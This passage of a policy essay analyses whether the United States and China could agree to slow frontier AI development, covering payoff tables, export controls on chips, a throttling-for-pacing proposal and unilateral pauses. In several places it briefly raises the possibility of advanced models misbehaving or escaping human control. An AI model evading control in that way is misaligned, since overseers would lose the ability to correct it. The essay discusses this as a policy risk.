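Suppose instead that China would prefer winning, so that a Chinese victory is worth 5 to it rather than 3. China then does better by racing whatever the United States does. The United States can work this out, so it races too, even though its own preferences haven't changed, and both end up with 1. Inspectors would alert Washington to the cheating sooner, but that alone wouldn't give China a reason to stop. Someone would have to make cheating worth less than 4, either by penalizing it or by resuming the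 race so quickly that the cheater gains little. A quick response might not be possible if recursive self-improvement made a lead of a few weeks decisive.

The table works the same way if the United States is the country that prefers to win, and there is some evidence that it does. Berkowitz notes that Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is beating China. Amodei wants a coalition strong enough to contain China, which suggests he values winning fairly highly, though he also fears what an uncontrolled race would do. Hassabis's answers at Davos fit the first version of the table much better.

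The evidence on whether China would take part is mixed. Its official statements favour joint restraint, but such statements are easy to make. Beijing's main AI strategy is to spread the technology through the economy, and a speaker on the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* describes China as running "a different kind of race" from the American one to AGI. The Communist Party also has an obvious reason to dislike any system it can't control. But several Chinese companies say they are aiming for AGI, and the government might stop favouring restraint if it thought China was about to win the race to AGI.

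The payoffs would also change if both governments came to believe that whoever finished first would probably lose control of the system. Winning would then be worth less than 4 to either of them, and the first table would apply. Good evidence about how advanced models misbehave could therefore do more to bring about an agreement than another summit, if Chinese scientists could examine it and found it convincing.

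### How much leverage the United States has

If trust and verification aren't enough, the United States would need a way to pressure China. The largest US advantage is computing power, which Anthropic calls the most important ingredient for developing frontier models.

A lead in chips doesn't produce an equal lead in models, though. Anthropic thinks stricter controls could put American models up to two years ahead, but Chinese models now seem to be only months behind. This is partly because Chinese developers have rented American chips abroad, probably bought smuggled ones, and learned from American models' outputs. If the United States closed those routes, its lead in models could grow.

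The November rule is meant to close one of them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres will need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres will have to identify their end users. How much this slows Chinese companies will depend on what officials count as significant and whether anyone checks the lists of users.

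Smuggling is harder to measure. Tang reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Smuggling weakens the export controls, but it is also evidence that they provide leverage, because buyers wouldn't pay smugglers for chips they could easily replace.

It is less clear whether Beijing itself wants American chips. In December 2025, The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* argued that the United States was offering chips that China didn't want, partly because it feared trade disruption. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they may buy under licence. Bessent saw "a paucity of orders" in November 2026. These accounts can all be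 true if the companies want H200s but the government would rather they bought from Huawei. In that case, offering more H200s wouldn't tempt the people who would have to sign a treaty, but offering better chips, or the machines that make them, might.

Chinese companies have run DeepSeek's models on Huawei's Ascend chips since early 2025. Answering users' questions is easier than training a frontier model, but using Huawei's chips for it frees Nvidia chips for training. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips, and he may be right. But American leverage will shrink as Huawei catches up, so a government that wants to offer China chips in exchange for restraint should probably try soon.

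China can apply pressure of its own. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need, and it restricted their export in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States. If the United States threatened to cut off more technology, China would probably threaten to restrict those exports again.

### Permanent second place

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a bargain in *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (Salib, 2026), which they wrote after the laboratories' September calls for a slowdown. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China and use the threat to get a mutual deal.

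The premise is convincing, which is awkward for Amodei. A treaty that held both countries to the same reduced speed would keep China permanently behind the United States. The Cold War missile treaties that Amodei uses as his model accepted rough equality between the two sides, and it is hard to imagine Moscow signing them otherwise.

A ceiling on capabilities would be easier for China to accept. If neither country could go past a fixed level until both had adequate safeguards, the United States would reach that level first and have to wait, which would give China time to catch up. For the same reason, an American president would find the ceiling harder to accept. Altman and Brockman proposed thresholds of this kind for companies, where they might help OpenAI against Anthropic.

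Throttling would work in the second version of the table, in which China prefers winning. If tighter controls cut the value of racing from 5 to below 4, China would do better by slowing down. But the threat of tighter controls gives China a reason to agree only if the United States will not tighten them when China slows down. The November rule makes agreement harder, because the United States has carried out part of the threat without asking for anything in return. It could still offer to relax the rule, but lawmakers who think the controls are already too weak would object.

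Because China is behind, a threat could also lead it to conclude that it must act before the controls take effect, for example by stealing model weights or putting pressure on Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A throttling threat is therefore safest alongside a clear offer of parity or near-parity. Salib and Goldstein's premise seems to require such an offer, since they say China won't accept being permanently second, and giving in to the threat alone could leave it there.

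### Slowing down alone

The United States could also slow down without a deal. The risk depends on how much it slows down, and people debating this often mix up slowdowns of very different sizes.

Modest safety rules would cost almost nothing in the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* looks at the actual bills, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and points out that they mostly ask the biggest companies for things like publishing the rules they set for their models' behaviour. Suppose that such rules added 2% to the cost of training, which is probably generous. If costs fall fourfold a year, the delay is:

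ln 1.02 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.014 years, or about five days

Export controls and security against theft matter far more to competition with China than the five days at stake under these rules. A company that says the rules would hand the future to China is implying that those five days would decide the outcome.

A longer slowdown would use up the American lead. With a nine-month lead, the United States could stop for nine months, or work at half speed for 18, before China caught up. This assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their present pace. They might not, because some of their progress comes from studying and distilling American models, and they would have less to learn from if American companies stopped releasing better ones. Hassabis said in January that Chinese laboratories had not yet shown they could go beyond the frontier. If he is right, China would slow down a little when the United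 States did, but nobody knows by how much, and it would be rash to plan on it.

When Amodei suggested spending six months on safety, he had in mind a two-year American lead. The actual lead is several months, so a unilateral delay of two or three months seems acceptable, but a delay of a year does not unless American models pose a greater danger than Chinese ones. Someone who thinks the next generation of models will probably escape control should stop anyway, because losing the race to China is better than building a system that nobody can control.

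The United States might also persuade China to pause by pausing first. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later. Earlier, in 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons after making parallel promises, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 with some of the largest explosions in history. In both cases the other side could see most of what was happening, at least when a weapon exploded. China would not be able to see whether an American laboratory had stopped training, so a unilateral pause would need outside evaluators whom Chinese officials had some reason to believe.

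A unilateral pause might weaken Salib and Goldstein's bargain, since China has less reason to offer anything in return for a pause it is already getting. The United States could reduce that problem by setting an end date and offering to extend the pause if China joined. A two-month delay on those terms would give up part of the US lead, but it would give Washington better evidence of China's preferences than official statements do. The example of 1991 may not reassure Beijing much, though, because the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Gorbachev's reply.
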